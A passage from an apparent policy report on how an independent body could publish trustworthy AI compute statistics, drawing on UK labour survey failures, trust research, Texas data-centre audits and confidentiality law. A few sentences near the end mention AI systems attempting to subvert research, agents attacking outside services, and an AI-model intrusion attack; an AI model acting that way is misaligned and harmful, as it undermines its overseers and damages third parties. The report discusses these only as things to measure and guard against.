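Journalists can also get early access in a lock-in, where they read the figures in a secure room and prepare accurate stories to publish at release. The US Department of Labor abolished its lock-ins in 2020. One journalist had used his phone inside. Critics also objected that news agencies could send the figures from the room to high-speed traders at the exact release time, while everyone else waited for the website to load.

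Private producers may also be tempted to sell early access to their figures. High-speed traders once paid to receive the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment two seconds before everyone else, and market prices adjusted to the news in about a fifth of a second. A hedge fund might make a similar offer to an AI data body that is short of money, so the body's charter should forbid such sales from the start.

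### Shares in AI companies

Early access to a compute total could be valuable because several of the companies involved are publicly traded, including SpaceX and the owners of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, as is Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry. If the total were about to rise from 8.0 to 12.1, an official who saw it the day before publication could buy Nvidia shares and expect other investors to follow.

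Release timing matters especially to a company preparing to list, because investors' expectations set the price of its first shares. Suppose a report on the automation of AI research were due the week of the listing. The company and its bankers would want it published before they set the price if it showed rapid progress across the industry, and afterwards if it showed a slowdown. A fixed calendar would let the body refuse either request without considering who would gain.

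The British evidence doesn't show how large the effect on shares would be. Kurov and colleagues found that none of the ten announcements they studied reliably moved futures on London's main share index. But that index covers a hundred companies, and news about inflation can be good for some and bad for others. A compute total would cover a handful of companies, so a leak could well be worth more.

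Developers would have an advantage that the body couldn't remove, because each knows its own figures before anyone else does. For Company C, the largest, those figures make up 39% of the total. The body should therefore not let companies see the total early, even to check it for errors, since each can check its own return. It could also bar its staff from owning shares in AI developers and chipmakers.

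### Who reviews the statisticians

Outside reviewers can judge the quality of the work on behalf of readers, as long as the producer doesn't control who they are or what they publish.

Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) uses its own staff and decides what they examine. It can accredit statistics that meet its code's standards for trustworthiness, quality and value. It publishes its reviews and many of the letters it exchanges with producers. OSR's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026), for example, repeats the twelve recommendations OSR made to the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in 2025 and describes what ONS did about each. OSR judges that ONS had fully met four and partly met eight, and lists what remains to be done. OSR's main sanctions are public criticism and the loss of accreditation, and it cannot fine producers.

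The European system uses peer reviewers. In the latest round, from 2021 to 2023, each national statistical office assessed its own compliance with the European code. A small team, mostly statisticians from other countries but with a member from Eurostat, then interviewed the office's staff and users. Eurostat organised the teams and published their reports, including points on which the national office disagreed. It also follows up on the improvements each office promises. Peers know where statistical offices tend to hide their problems, though they may be lenient with colleagues who could later review them.

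The EIA runs its own Independent Expert Review Program, which the American Statistical Association partly credited in 2024 for the agency's transparency. An agency that runs its own reviews can choose specialists who know the subject well, but critics may suspect it of choosing friendly ones. Outside review also depends on people being free to talk. In 2025 the association could not update its rating of the EIA's safeguards for statistical integrity because statistical agencies were hesitant to communicate with outsiders or not allowed to.

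A compute body would have trouble finding independent reviewers, because most people who can read a developer's training logs work for a developer, have worked for one, or might want to. A statistical society or national academy could choose a mixed team and publish its members' financial interests. Companies should not control the text of the review the way Anthropic did when it redacted most of METR's best evidence. The reviewers could remove individual companies' data themselves, under the same secrecy rules as the body's staff.

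### How the UK Labour Force Survey lost its standing

ONS had legal independence, published methods and an outside regulator, but users still stopped believing the Labour Force Survey, one of its most important sources. Interviewers ask a sample of households who has a job and who is looking for one. ONS uses the answers to calculate the rates of employment, unemployment and inactivity (neither working nor looking for work).

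Fewer and fewer households answered the UK's Labour Force Survey. City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* gives response rates of 39% in 2019 and 13% in 2023. *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026) gives 47.6% in the summer of 2013 and a low of 14.6% a decade later, when about 14,000 households in Great Britain took part. *Labour force survey 'collapsed to only five individuals' ONS internal emails reveal* (Uhlig) describes emails in which an ONS deputy director warned senior colleagues in October 2023 that the sample for one industry had collapsed to five people.

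Small samples make estimates vary more, and low response rates can also bias them. Suppose 75% of people have jobs, but they are harder to reach, so 12% of them reply compared with 15% of everyone else. If interviewers approach 10,000 people, they get 900 replies from people with jobs and 375 from people without. The estimated employment rate is then 71% instead of 75%. Approaching ten times as many people would make the estimate look much more precise without reducing this bias.

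ONS suspended the survey's estimates that October. When it brought them back in February 2024, it labelled them "official statistics in development" rather than accredited official statistics.

### What went wrong inside ONS

Devereux (2025), in *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, attributes most of the damage to ONS itself. Devereux, a former senior civil servant, held over 65 interviews, mostly with senior staff, and met another 150 staff in groups. He traced the survey's failure to a budgeting mistake. ONS had underspent in 2021–22, and to avoid doing so again it let some departments spend faster than their budgets allowed. Their spending forced ONS to make cuts across the organisation during the year, including in household surveys, which had not overspent. The resulting shortage of interviewers lasted into the next year, so ONS removed the extra households it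 had added to the sample during the pandemic, and the survey failed almost immediately.

The cuts hit a survey that was already weak and that managers found less exciting than new projects. ONS had £178 million over three years for a service linking different sets of government data, and its scarce experts moved to the newly funded work. Staff had warned about the quality of core statistics, but Devereux found that some senior people preferred to say that those who raised problems lacked accountability. Several staff told him that "realistic" should have been among ONS's official values, which were to be radical, ambitious, inclusive and sustainable.

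The overseers also failed. In September 2026 a committee of MPs criticised the Statistics Authority's board and the Cabinet Office, the government department responsible for ONS, for not taking appropriate action when the problems emerged. UK Parliament's *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026) adds that the board's chair and the National Statistician both stepped down during the inquiry. Devereux is a little kinder to the board. He says it had various concerns and expressed them, but he thinks stronger intervention might have brought change sooner.

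The Office for Statistics Regulation found in *Action Expected from ONS* that the survey's problems had damaged users' confidence in ONS as an organisation, although the faults it identified did not extend to all ONS statistics. Both the faults and the slow response frustrated users.

### The repair so far

ONS returned to interviewing people in their homes, paid respondents more, restored the extra households and hired more interviewers. It got answers from 42,398 people between July and September 2024, 45% more than a year earlier (Dojan, 2024, *ONS reports progress on labour force data collection*). In August 2026, McKeown and Woolford (2026) told the regulator, OSR, that response levels were similar to those before the pandemic (*Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*). Both are ONS directors, so their account is not independent, but OSR had also found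 in April that national estimates were more precise. It added that the sample was still too small for detailed regional figures and that too many households were dropping out between interviews.

ONS has also begun to measure the error in its old figures. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes research that linked survey answers to the tax records employers file when they pay staff. The researchers then reweighted the survey to match the tax records, after allowing for differences in who counts as an employee. This raised the employment rate for early 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly a third of a million people. It lowered the rate at the height of the pandemic and hardly changed it in 2025.

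The published figures had therefore probably exaggerated the post-pandemic rise in inactivity that had worried policymakers. ONS presented the work as a proof of concept and did not revise the official series, because the method needs more testing. Still, it is useful for an office to publish evidence against its own numbers before deciding what to do about them.

The repair has had setbacks. ONS is developing an online replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, and running both surveys at once has strained its resources. According to UKPOL's *ONS Admits Error Affecting Labour Market Data*, ONS assigned too few interviewers to the old survey from 3 May to 10 June 2026 while it worked on the new one, and this lowered the quality of July's figures. In April, ONS had thought it would most likely switch to the new survey in 2027.

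The survey's latest figures are also still hard to interpret. FE News reports that the employment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in the three months to September 2026, while the number of employees on payrolls fell by 32,000. ONS explained that the rate rose partly because it had replaced one group of households in the sample with another that was more likely to work. It now advises readers to use the tax records to judge changes in employment.

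In August 2026 ONS dropped the "in development" label but decided not to seek accreditation for the old survey again, because it wanted OSR to assess the new one instead. OSR then changed the accreditation of the affected statistics from suspended to cancelled. In *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford*, Humpherson, who heads OSR, lists 20 sets of statistics, on subjects as varied as trade union membership and the Welsh language, 13 of which came from other organisations. He wrote that the decision did not reflect concerns about quality. The survey therefore lost its accreditation permanently after its quality had improved, which a casual reader could easily misunderstand.

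### What a new AI series could copy

An AI data body could use the "in development" label from its first release. In Britain, statistics producers use this label to tell readers that they are still testing their methods and want comments on them. Readers of a new compute series would deserve the same warning, since companies would still be learning to fill in the form and staff would not yet know how large the usual errors were. Waiting until the figures are good enough could mean publishing them too late to be useful, because the field is moving so fast.

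The danger is that the label becomes a permanent excuse. The Labour Force Survey's estimates carried it for two and a half years. To prevent this, the body could announce at the start what would have to happen before it removed the label. For the compute total, it might require that:

- all five developers had reported for four quarters in a row
- revisions had changed the total by less than 5% on average
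- an outside review had found no serious fault in the method.

If the series hadn't met these conditions after two years, the body would have to explain why and either change the method or stop publishing the figure. The body could also put the label back on a mature series after a major change in how developers train models.

Outside records would help, as the tax records did for ONS. A developer that rents its chips is billed by a cloud provider, and one that owns them has purchase and electricity records. If the body compared these records with the returns every quarter, it might notice within months that a company was leaving out part of its training. ONS needed tax records because many households did not reply. The AI body would need outside records even if every company replied, because one careless or dishonest return could distort the total.

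A small body should also start with few figures. ONS promised to cut its output by 10% in 2026, and its *Latest steps reaffirm commitment to quality over quantity* lists work it would stop, such as its analysis of the night-time economy. A body that launched all 14 AI research metrics described earlier would soon have to make similar cuts, after respondents had already built systems to report the dropped figures. The body could begin with compute and add one measure of automation after a year.

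New measures would still compete with old ones for money and attention, and would be more interesting to work on. The body could protect the old ones by giving each regular series its own budget and a date for its next quality review. The Office for Statistics Regulation asked the Office for National Statistics (ONS) for a prioritised programme of such reviews in its *Systemic Review of Economic Statistics produced by ONS* (2025). Staff who find a problem also need someone to tell besides their own manager. At ONS, staff who knew the survey was failing reported it, but those who could have paid for more interviewers didn't act in time.

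## What do surveys and experiments show about trust in statistics?

Statistical offices announce release dates, publish methods and invite reviewers partly because they expect this to increase trust, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Rodgers (2026) reviewed the research for Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) in *Trust and official statistics*. Few studies dealt with official statistics, so the review also covers trust in governments, scientists and the media. In its response, *Statistics for the public good*, OSR accepts that existing evidence does not definitively show even how much people trust official statistics.

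Many of the existing studies report correlations. In Luxembourg, people who trusted official statistics were more likely to trust other public bodies. In France, they also tended to trust the government, parliament and president. One kind of trust may cause the other, or some people may trust institutions in general more than others do.

David Hand suggests that a new body could get someone people already trust to vouch for it. OSR says nobody has yet found evidence on whether official statistics can gain trust this way. An endorsement from a respected academy might still help an AI data body, though that is a guess.

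### What the British public says

The main British evidence comes from the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), an independent research organisation. For *Public Confidence in Official Statistics* (2024), NatCen wrote to 8,800 addresses, invited up to two adults at each to answer online or on paper, and offered each a £10 voucher. Between October and December 2023, 2,364 people took part. The table gives the main results among those who expressed an opinion.

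| View | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| ONS keeps personal information confidential | 90% |
| I trust the Office for National Statistics (ONS) | 87% |
| I trust ONS statistics | 85% |
| Official statistics are accurate | 83% |
| ONS statistics are free from political interference | 72% |
| Employment statistics are free from political interference | 56% |
| Crime statistics are free from political interference | 53% |
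| The government presents official statistics honestly | 32% |
| Newspapers present official statistics honestly | 25% |

ONS was trusted more than the courts (82%) and the Bank of England (79%), and much more than the government (31%). Its rating also hardly changed over five years. The UK Statistics Authority's *Public confidence in official statistics* gives 88% for 2018 and 89% for 2021. By contrast, trust in the government, the civil service and the police fell between 2021 and 2023. Northern Ireland's statistical agency, NISRA, found a similar level of trust in autumn 2024, when 83% of people trusted its statistics.

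People trust statistics much more than they trust what politicians do with them. In 2023 the gap was 53 percentage points (85% against 32%). An earlier NatCen survey, described in Research Live's *British public trust ONS statistics, ‘but not how they are used’*, found the same gap (81% against 28%). Knowing the statistics well doesn't seem to close the gap. NatCen found that people who used ONS statistics were more likely than others to think them accurate, but no more likely to think that the government presented them honestly.

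Politicians' behaviour can also damage trust in the figures themselves. Among the minority who distrusted ONS statistics, 49% gave misrepresentation by politicians as a reason, and 41% said the government had an interest in the results or manipulated them. An AI data body could therefore lose some people's trust because a minister misused its compute total, even if the total was right. This is a practical reason to follow the UN principle that lets statisticians comment on misuse. The British public would probably approve, since 95% thought it important for an independent body to speak out when someone misuses statistics. Yet 56% had never heard of OSR, the body that does this, so knowledge of its work can't explain most people's trust.

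### How much the 87% means

The main results, including this figure, exclude people who couldn't or wouldn't answer. Respondents could skip a question, but the questionnaire didn't display a "don't know" option. If a quarter of respondents had no opinion, 87% of the rest would be only 65% of the whole sample. NatCen recorded far more "don't knows" in 2018, when interviewers visited people at home, than in 2021 or 2023. It can't tell whether the public had learned more or the later surveys had attracted more interested people.

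Most people invited to take part also didn't reply. NatCen estimates that 15.5% of eligible adults took part, and people who distrust official statistics may be less willing to fill in a survey about them. Suppose 75% of adults trusted ONS and 18% of them replied, compared with 8% of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 15.5%, as in the real survey, and 87% of those who replied would say they trusted ONS. The true figure could therefore be 12 points lower than the published one. NatCen weights its results by characteristics such as age and education, but that can't correct for a difference in trust between people who replied and people with the same characteristics who didn't.

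Even sincere answers may reflect little knowledge of ONS. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it, yet 72% of those in this group who gave an opinion said they trusted it, compared with 91% among people who had heard of it. Rodgers describes a similar attitude in a 2019 survey about science, in which people said they trusted science largely because they had no reason not to. Only 16% of all those with an opinion trusted ONS "a great deal", while most said they "tend to trust" it.

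The survey's timing gives an unplanned test of whether public trust follows the quality of statistics. NatCen was collecting answers in October 2023 when ONS suspended its Labour Force Survey estimates because too few people were responding, yet 80% of people with an opinion agreed that ONS employment figures reflected what was happening in the country. Many more people doubted the figures' political independence than their accuracy.

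The Statistics Authority's chair, Robert Chote, warned when the results came out that the next survey might show some change because of the system's recent difficulties. Trust may well have fallen once more people heard about them, but a statistical office that relied on its trust rating to detect problems would have found them too late. An AI data body should measure public trust, but use audits and revisions to judge the quality of its figures.

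### Admitting uncertainty

A body that publishes its margin of error might worry that readers will think it incompetent. Experts and journalists have long assumed that admitting uncertainty undermines trust, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*. This is one of the few beliefs about trust in statistics that researchers have tested by experiment.

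*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. One repeated an earlier experiment with a national sample, and another took place on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and others were told in words that it was uncertain. The researchers compared how much each group trusted the number and its source.

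People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when it was described in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that a numerical range makes people less confident in the number, as it should, without making them lose trust in its source. This slightly overstates the result, since the experiments also found a small loss of trust in sources. But that loss was much smaller than people who fear admitting uncertainty usually expect.

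The pandemic was a harder test, because people had strong feelings about the figures. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in several countries for their first study. A numerical range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. In later studies, a verbal warning reduced trust in both, though the effect varied between countries and subjects. The likely reason for the difference is that readers given only a vague warning have to imagine how wrong the figure might be.

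Rodgers cites a finding by Kerr and colleagues that publishing a range could also limit the damage to trust when a figure is later revised. If the body published a compute total of 8.0 with a likely range of 7.6 to 8.4, and later revised it to 8.3, readers could see that the new figure was within the range. If it had published only 8.0, readers might think the original figure was a mistake.

These experiments mostly measured what people thought just after reading a number, so they don't show how readers would feel about a source that had given ranges every quarter for five years. That record could help the body if most later figures fell within the ranges, and hurt it badly if they didn't.

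### How Argentines used false figures

Readers may also think a figure is deliberately wrong. A 2011 paper from the UK Statistics Authority, which Rodgers quotes, argued that "less trust means less use and less value". Argentina's false inflation rate made it possible to test this.

In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), the economists Alberto Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied how households' beliefs about inflation changed during the years of manipulation. In a survey experiment, they also gave people different inflation rates from official and unofficial sources, then measured people's beliefs about inflation.

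Suppose a household thinks inflation is 24% and then hears an official rate of 8%. It could react in three ways:

- It believes the official rate and gives it the same weight as its own estimate. Its new belief is 16%, halfway between 8% and 24%.
- It ignores the official rate and still believes 24%.
- It knows that the official rate is usually about 12 points too low, so it treats 8% as 20%. Giving that the same weight as its own estimate, it ends up at 22%.

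Researchers can tell these households apart by varying the inflation figures they show them and the sources of those figures. A household that ignores official figures will give the same estimate whether it sees an official rate of 8% or 10%. One that corrects for the bias will give an estimate one percentage point higher when it sees 10%, and will react to an official rate of 8% much as it would to a private estimate of 20%.

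On the whole, Argentines adjusted the official inflation figures for bias and used the result, rather than believing the figures or ignoring them. So people can use a figure without trusting the office that published it. Argentines also reacted more strongly to news that inflation was rising than to news that it was falling.

The correction worked because Argentines had a good idea of the size of the bias. They could see shop prices, and private estimates were available. In the standard model of this kind of learning, the weight a person gives to a new figure is

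weight = V ÷ (V + N + B)

where V measures how unsure the person was beforehand, N the ordinary error in the figure, and B how unsure the person is about its bias. In the example, V and N are equal and the household knows the bias exactly, so B is zero and the weight is one half. If V and N are both 4 and B rises to 8, the weight falls to a quarter. The household would then move only from 24% to 23%.

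Readers would be much less sure of the size of the bias in a compute total than in Argentina's inflation rate, because they would have less to check the total against. If they suspected political pressure but couldn't tell whether it had moved the total by 5% or 30%, they would have to discount the total heavily. A distorted compute total would therefore probably lose more of its usefulness than Argentina's inflation rate did, even among readers who corrected carefully for bias.

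### What carries over to AI data

In most of this research, members of the general public answer questions about familiar subjects such as jobs, prices and immigration. The first users of a compute total would be officials, researchers, investors and rival developers, and the surveys provide little evidence about people like them. In NatCen's survey, 99% of frequent users of ONS statistics trusted ONS, compared with 82% of people who had never used them. But only about 4% of the sample, or some 95 people, were frequent users. People who distrust a source also tend to stop using it, so the difference doesn't show that using statistics creates trust.

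Investors' behaviour is better evidence of their trust than opinion polls. When ONS ended routine early access to its statistics for ministers and officials in 2017, the pound began to move less before releases and more just after them. Traders were treating the published figures as news. A body publishing compute data could look for the same pattern in chipmakers' share prices, though with quarterly releases, a clear answer would take years.

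Researchers and rival developers would also be harder to convince than the public. They would know that a compute total has errors, so they might distrust one published without a range. Rodgers reports a parallel in weather forecasting, where people expect some uncertainty and stating it can increase trust. A developer could also check that the body had recorded its own return correctly, but only if the body showed it the record. It would still have to take the other companies' returns on trust.

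Public opinion would matter later, if legislators began to use the figures in arguments about AI. People often complain that official statistics don't match their own experience. In October 2022, for example, the headline British inflation rate was about 11%, but the poorest tenth of households faced 12.5%, so the official figure seemed wrong to many of them. This might be less of a problem for a total of training compute, because people have no experience of their own to compare it with. They could be more likely to doubt a figure for the share of AI research that AI systems do, because people who use AI at work will have their own idea of what it can do.

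Explaining the figures more fully might not win over sceptics either. Rodgers describes a 1995 study in which people who knew more about research on human embryos, a contentious subject, had more negative attitudes towards it. People who fear AI could likewise understand a compute total and become more worried. That would be a reasonable response to the figure and wouldn't mean they distrusted the body, so a survey would need to ask about worry over AI and trust in the body separately.

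### Has a reform ever raised trust?

None of these studies shows that making a statistical office more independent, or improving its review and release rules, raised public trust in it. UK surveys of confidence in official statistics go back to 2004, but they can't isolate the effect of creating the UK Statistics Authority, which began work in April 2008. Any change in confidence after that could also reflect the questions' move to a different survey, British Social Attitudes, in 2009, or the financial crisis's effect on people's opinion of public institutions.

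The end of early access in 2017 shows why the effect might be hard to find even with better surveys. Ending it probably stopped leaks and so made the system more trustworthy. But most people had never heard of early access, so they had no reason to think better of ONS when it ended. The benefit went mainly to traders who had been losing money to people who traded on the leaks.

The Office for National Statistics tried to raise trust through a pilot advertising campaign in Birmingham, where fewer than 35% of households answered its surveys. It sent postcards to 762 households that were about to receive a survey invitation, showed them adverts through on-demand television services and put up digital billboards nearby. The adverts addressed worries that its field staff had reported, above all that the survey was a scam.

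The postcards seem to have made more people aware of ONS and reassured them that the survey was genuine, and may have persuaded some to take part. But ONS couldn't separate the effects of the postcards, adverts and billboards, or rule out outside influences such as a local strike by refuse collectors. It now recommends designing future campaigns so that researchers can measure the effect of each part separately. The pilot tested only communications, so even clear results would not have shown the effects of institutional reform.

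An AI data body could test some of its own rules before adopting them. For example, it could describe itself to two randomly chosen groups of officials and investors, tell only one group that developers would have seats on its board, and ask both how much they would rely on its figures. This experiment would measure first impressions of the rule, which matter for a body with no track record, but not how the same people would feel after the board had argued over an awkward figure.

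Measuring the effect of a real reform is harder. Suppose one country makes its statistical office independent and trust rises from 60% to 68%, while in a similar country without a reform it rises from 61% to 66%. The best estimate of the reform's effect is the 8-point rise minus the 5-point rise, or 3 points. But if each of the four surveys had 2,000 respondents, sampling error alone would give that estimate a margin of about 4 points either way. Researchers would need much larger surveys, or many more countries, to tell a modest gain from no gain.

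## What makes companies report, and report truthfully?

Even if the statisticians who compile a total are honest, readers may distrust it because they distrust the companies that supplied the figures. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) exists partly because Americans came to distrust oil statistics for this reason.

### Oil data in the 1973 crisis

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped exporting to the United States, and drivers queued for petrol. The government needed to know how much oil the country had, but it relied on figures that oil companies chose to supply. Those companies gained from higher prices, so they had a motive to exaggerate the shortage.

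*Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes from congressional hearings in 1974. Senator Glenn Beall said citizens were asking whether there was really a shortage. Another speaker said "People are afraid of being taken for suckers" because they couldn't get a straight story.

The energy companies' figures may have been correct, but nobody outside the industry could tell. Congress created the Federal Energy Administration in 1974 to collect data from the companies, and in 1976 it added an office for energy information. A year later, this office became the Energy Information Administration (EIA), under a law that also protects its independence.

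### Data centres today

The EIA currently knows little about another industry, data centres. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data centre operators, which found that only Google had revealed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Meta and Apple were the only ones that regularly reported their data centres' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's.

The EIA has the power to demand such figures, but companies can challenge its demands in court. In 2024 it used emergency authority to start surveying cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres also use a lot of electricity. Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use* reports that the EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming it was rushed and invasive.

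The EIA has moved more slowly with AI data centres. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where its staff had identified 196 companies that operate data centres. In April it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the results would not be official statistics (EIA, 2026). It said the pilots would show which questions got good answers, and that a mandatory national survey would follow.

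On 27 November the EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The survey would cover every American data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or very roughly 700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The EIA expects 1,400 respondents to spend just under nine hours a year each on the form. It would publish only aggregate figures and plans to start in 2027.

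Despite the April letter, the notice leaves open whether companies would have to answer. It also lists no questions, so nobody outside the EIA knows whether the form will separate training AI models from running them for customers, as Maksimov recommends. If it doesn't, even a complete survey would reveal little about training compute.

The European Union already requires reports from smaller sites. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use each year to a European database, which publishes aggregates and keeps each site's figures confidential. The first returns were far from complete. The EU had left enforcement to its member countries, some of which were late to put the requirement into national law.

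### The Texas audit

Texas has surveyed data centres in three different ways, which helps show what gets companies to reply. The Texas Water Development Board sends large water users a survey that they must answer by law. Marfa Public Radio's *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (2026) reports that 17% of data centres answered the 2025 survey. KSAT's *Despite tough talk from Abbott and Paxton* (2026) later put the response at about 30% of 329 data centres. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, blames the low initial response partly on wrong contact details.

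Companies also faced only weak penalties for not answering. KSAT reports that the maximum fine is $500, that the board can't prosecute anyone, and that state officials didn't know whether any data centre had ever paid a fine. The state can withhold some new permits from a site that doesn't answer, but it can't revoke the site's existing permits.

The Public Utility Commission, which regulates electricity in Texas, ran a voluntary survey in 2026. According to Marfa Public Radio, 28 companies answered for 92 sites, under a third of the 341 in the state. In KRGV's *Texas leaders are asking data centers how much water they use*, a vice president of a trade group said companies had to protect competitive information and suggested that agencies could aggregate and anonymise the answers.

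That August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of planned data centres and wrote that any project failing to comply "must be denied". The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main power grid, carried it out. ERCOT stopped approving power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more, according to its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026). In September, Abbott also ordered the state's environmental regulator to halt their permits until the audit was complete, as reported in The National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

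Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes a form that ERCOT sent to 461 projects. The form had more than 250 questions, some about a project's finances and owners. Each company had to attest that its answers were accurate. In return, ERCOT promised to publish only aggregate results.

| Survey | Duty to answer | Main risk of not answering | Share that answered |
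|---|---|---|---|
| Water board, 2025 | State law | A fine of up to $500 and some permits | 17%, later about 30% |
| Utility commission, 2026 | None | None stated | Under a third |
| ERCOT, 2026 | Governor's order | Connection to the grid | 95% |

The 95% figure comes from KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. After receiving the companies' answers, ERCOT asked them to let it publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By 3 December, companies were open to this for only six projects.

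The high response doesn't show how much the promise of confidentiality helped, because ERCOT's projects were also under threat if they didn't respond. They also differed from the data centres in the water survey. A company waiting for a grid connection has a much stronger reason to answer the grid operator than a data centre that is already running has to avoid a $500 fine. To measure the effect of confidentiality alone, ERCOT would have had to promise it to some projects and not to others.

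Consent for only six of 461 projects is also weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks. Companies had little to gain by agreeing, and they had to release everything on the list or nothing. ERCOT's Chad Seely thought some worried about revealing their exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county. Some companies may not have got round to answering. Still, companies gave an authority information about more than 400 projects and agreed to make it public for almost none of them, and AI developers would probably do the same.

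Even with a 95% response rate, some answers may be false. A company that wants a grid connection has reason to understate its water use and overstate how ready it is to build. ERCOT checked the readiness of some of the largest projects in a separate exercise. According to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026), those projects had to supply documents such as a lease, property deed or permit.

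A government could put similar pressure on AI developers by making a complete return a condition of something they need, such as public contracts. The contracting office should learn only whether a developer has filed its return, because a developer that knew it could lose the contract over its answers would have a reason to change them.

### A promise with a law behind it

The answers to ERCOT's audit in Texas may soon reach a government less friendly to data centres. KEDT reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on them. ERCOT promised not to publish individual answers, but the audit's purpose was to help officials decide what to do about the projects. A statistical office would need to promise companies much more than that their individual answers won't be published.

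In the United States, that promise rests on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and revised in 2018. It applies when an agency collects data for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. Nobody may then use data that identifies a respondent for any other purpose without the respondent's consent, including law enforcement, regulation or anything else that affects the respondent's rights or benefits. The Act also exempts the returns from freedom-of-information requests. An employee or contractor who knowingly discloses them can face five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. The EIA plans to collect Form EIA-872 under this law.

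Companies have twice learned that promises of confidentiality can protect less than they seem to. In the late 1950s the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, was investigating the St. Regis Paper Company's purchases of other firms. The Commission demanded the copies St. Regis had kept of its reports to the Census Bureau. The law barred the Bureau from handing over the originals, and St. Regis argued that this protection meant little if another agency could demand the company's copies. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against St. Regis, because the law restricted what the Bureau did with the reports and didn't mention copies kept elsewhere. Congress extended the protection to those copies the following year.

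The EIA had a similar problem around 1991, when the Justice Department claimed company data that the agency had collected. The department's lawyers argued that energy laws from the 1970s entitled it to the data for enforcement, whatever the EIA had told the companies. Congress had written those laws when people wanted the government to learn more about oil companies, and had given less thought to what would make the companies answer frankly. CIPSEA later overrode those laws for data that the EIA collects purely for statistics.

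A law for an AI data body would therefore have to protect the drafts and copies of returns that developers keep, and state that it overrides other laws. A private body couldn't get this protection from a contract, because a court could still order it to hand over a developer's return. It could promise to fight the order and warn the developer, but its best defence would be to hold very little data.

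Such a law would not let a developer hide a breach by reporting it to statisticians. A regulator could not use the statistical return, but it could still demand the training logs under its own powers.

### NASA and the pilots

It may help to have companies report mistakes and near misses to an organisation that can't punish them. In December 1974 an airliner's crew descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

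The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no such power, began receiving the reports instead. Its staff read each report and may telephone the pilot with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the pilot's name to the pilot, so NASA keeps no record of the name that anyone could demand. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

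Reporting also helps protect pilots from penalties. If a pilot reports a violation to NASA within ten days and didn't commit it deliberately, the FAA will usually waive the penalty if it learns of the violation another way. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users not to use the number of reports to measure how often something happens.

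This model could work for counting attempts by AI systems to subvert research, which companies have good reasons to hide. AI incident-reporting laws send reports to government offices instead. But a neutral recipient would have more trouble keeping AI companies anonymous than NASA has with pilots. Any of thousands of pilots might have misread a particular instruction, whereas a report of 700 AI agents attacking outside services would identify the developer. The body would probably have to publish counts and general lessons and leave out the most recognisable details.

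### Keeping the returns from thieves

A law can deter officials from misusing data, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Because the body would hold returns from all five developers, a thief could get them all in one break-in instead of five.

In 2016, hackers broke into the system that public companies use to file financial reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and read earnings announcements before publication. The Commission later charged traders who, it said, had made more than $4 million from the information. An AI data body would hold fewer documents, but some could be worth more to a rival or a government. The intruder could also be an AI model, as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models showed.

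The simplest protection is to collect less. The body could ask for quarterly totals by activity and inspect the underlying logs on the company's premises. It could keep the companies' figures on computers without an internet connection. Or it could avoid holding separate figures by using secure multiparty computation, which lets companies calculate a combined total without revealing their own numbers.

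If the body deleted old returns to hold less data, it couldn't recalculate past totals under a new definition or investigate a company that turned out to have lied. It could compromise by keeping detailed returns for a fixed period, perhaps three years, and storing them separately from the data staff use every day.

### How banks shaded LIBOR

A company that trusts the body to keep its secrets may still send it a false number. The best-known case involved the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR), which helped set the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

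Each working day, a panel of large banks said what interest rate they could borrow at from other banks. In 2008 the panel for dollar loans had 16 members. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. This was supposed to make it hard for one bank to move the average.

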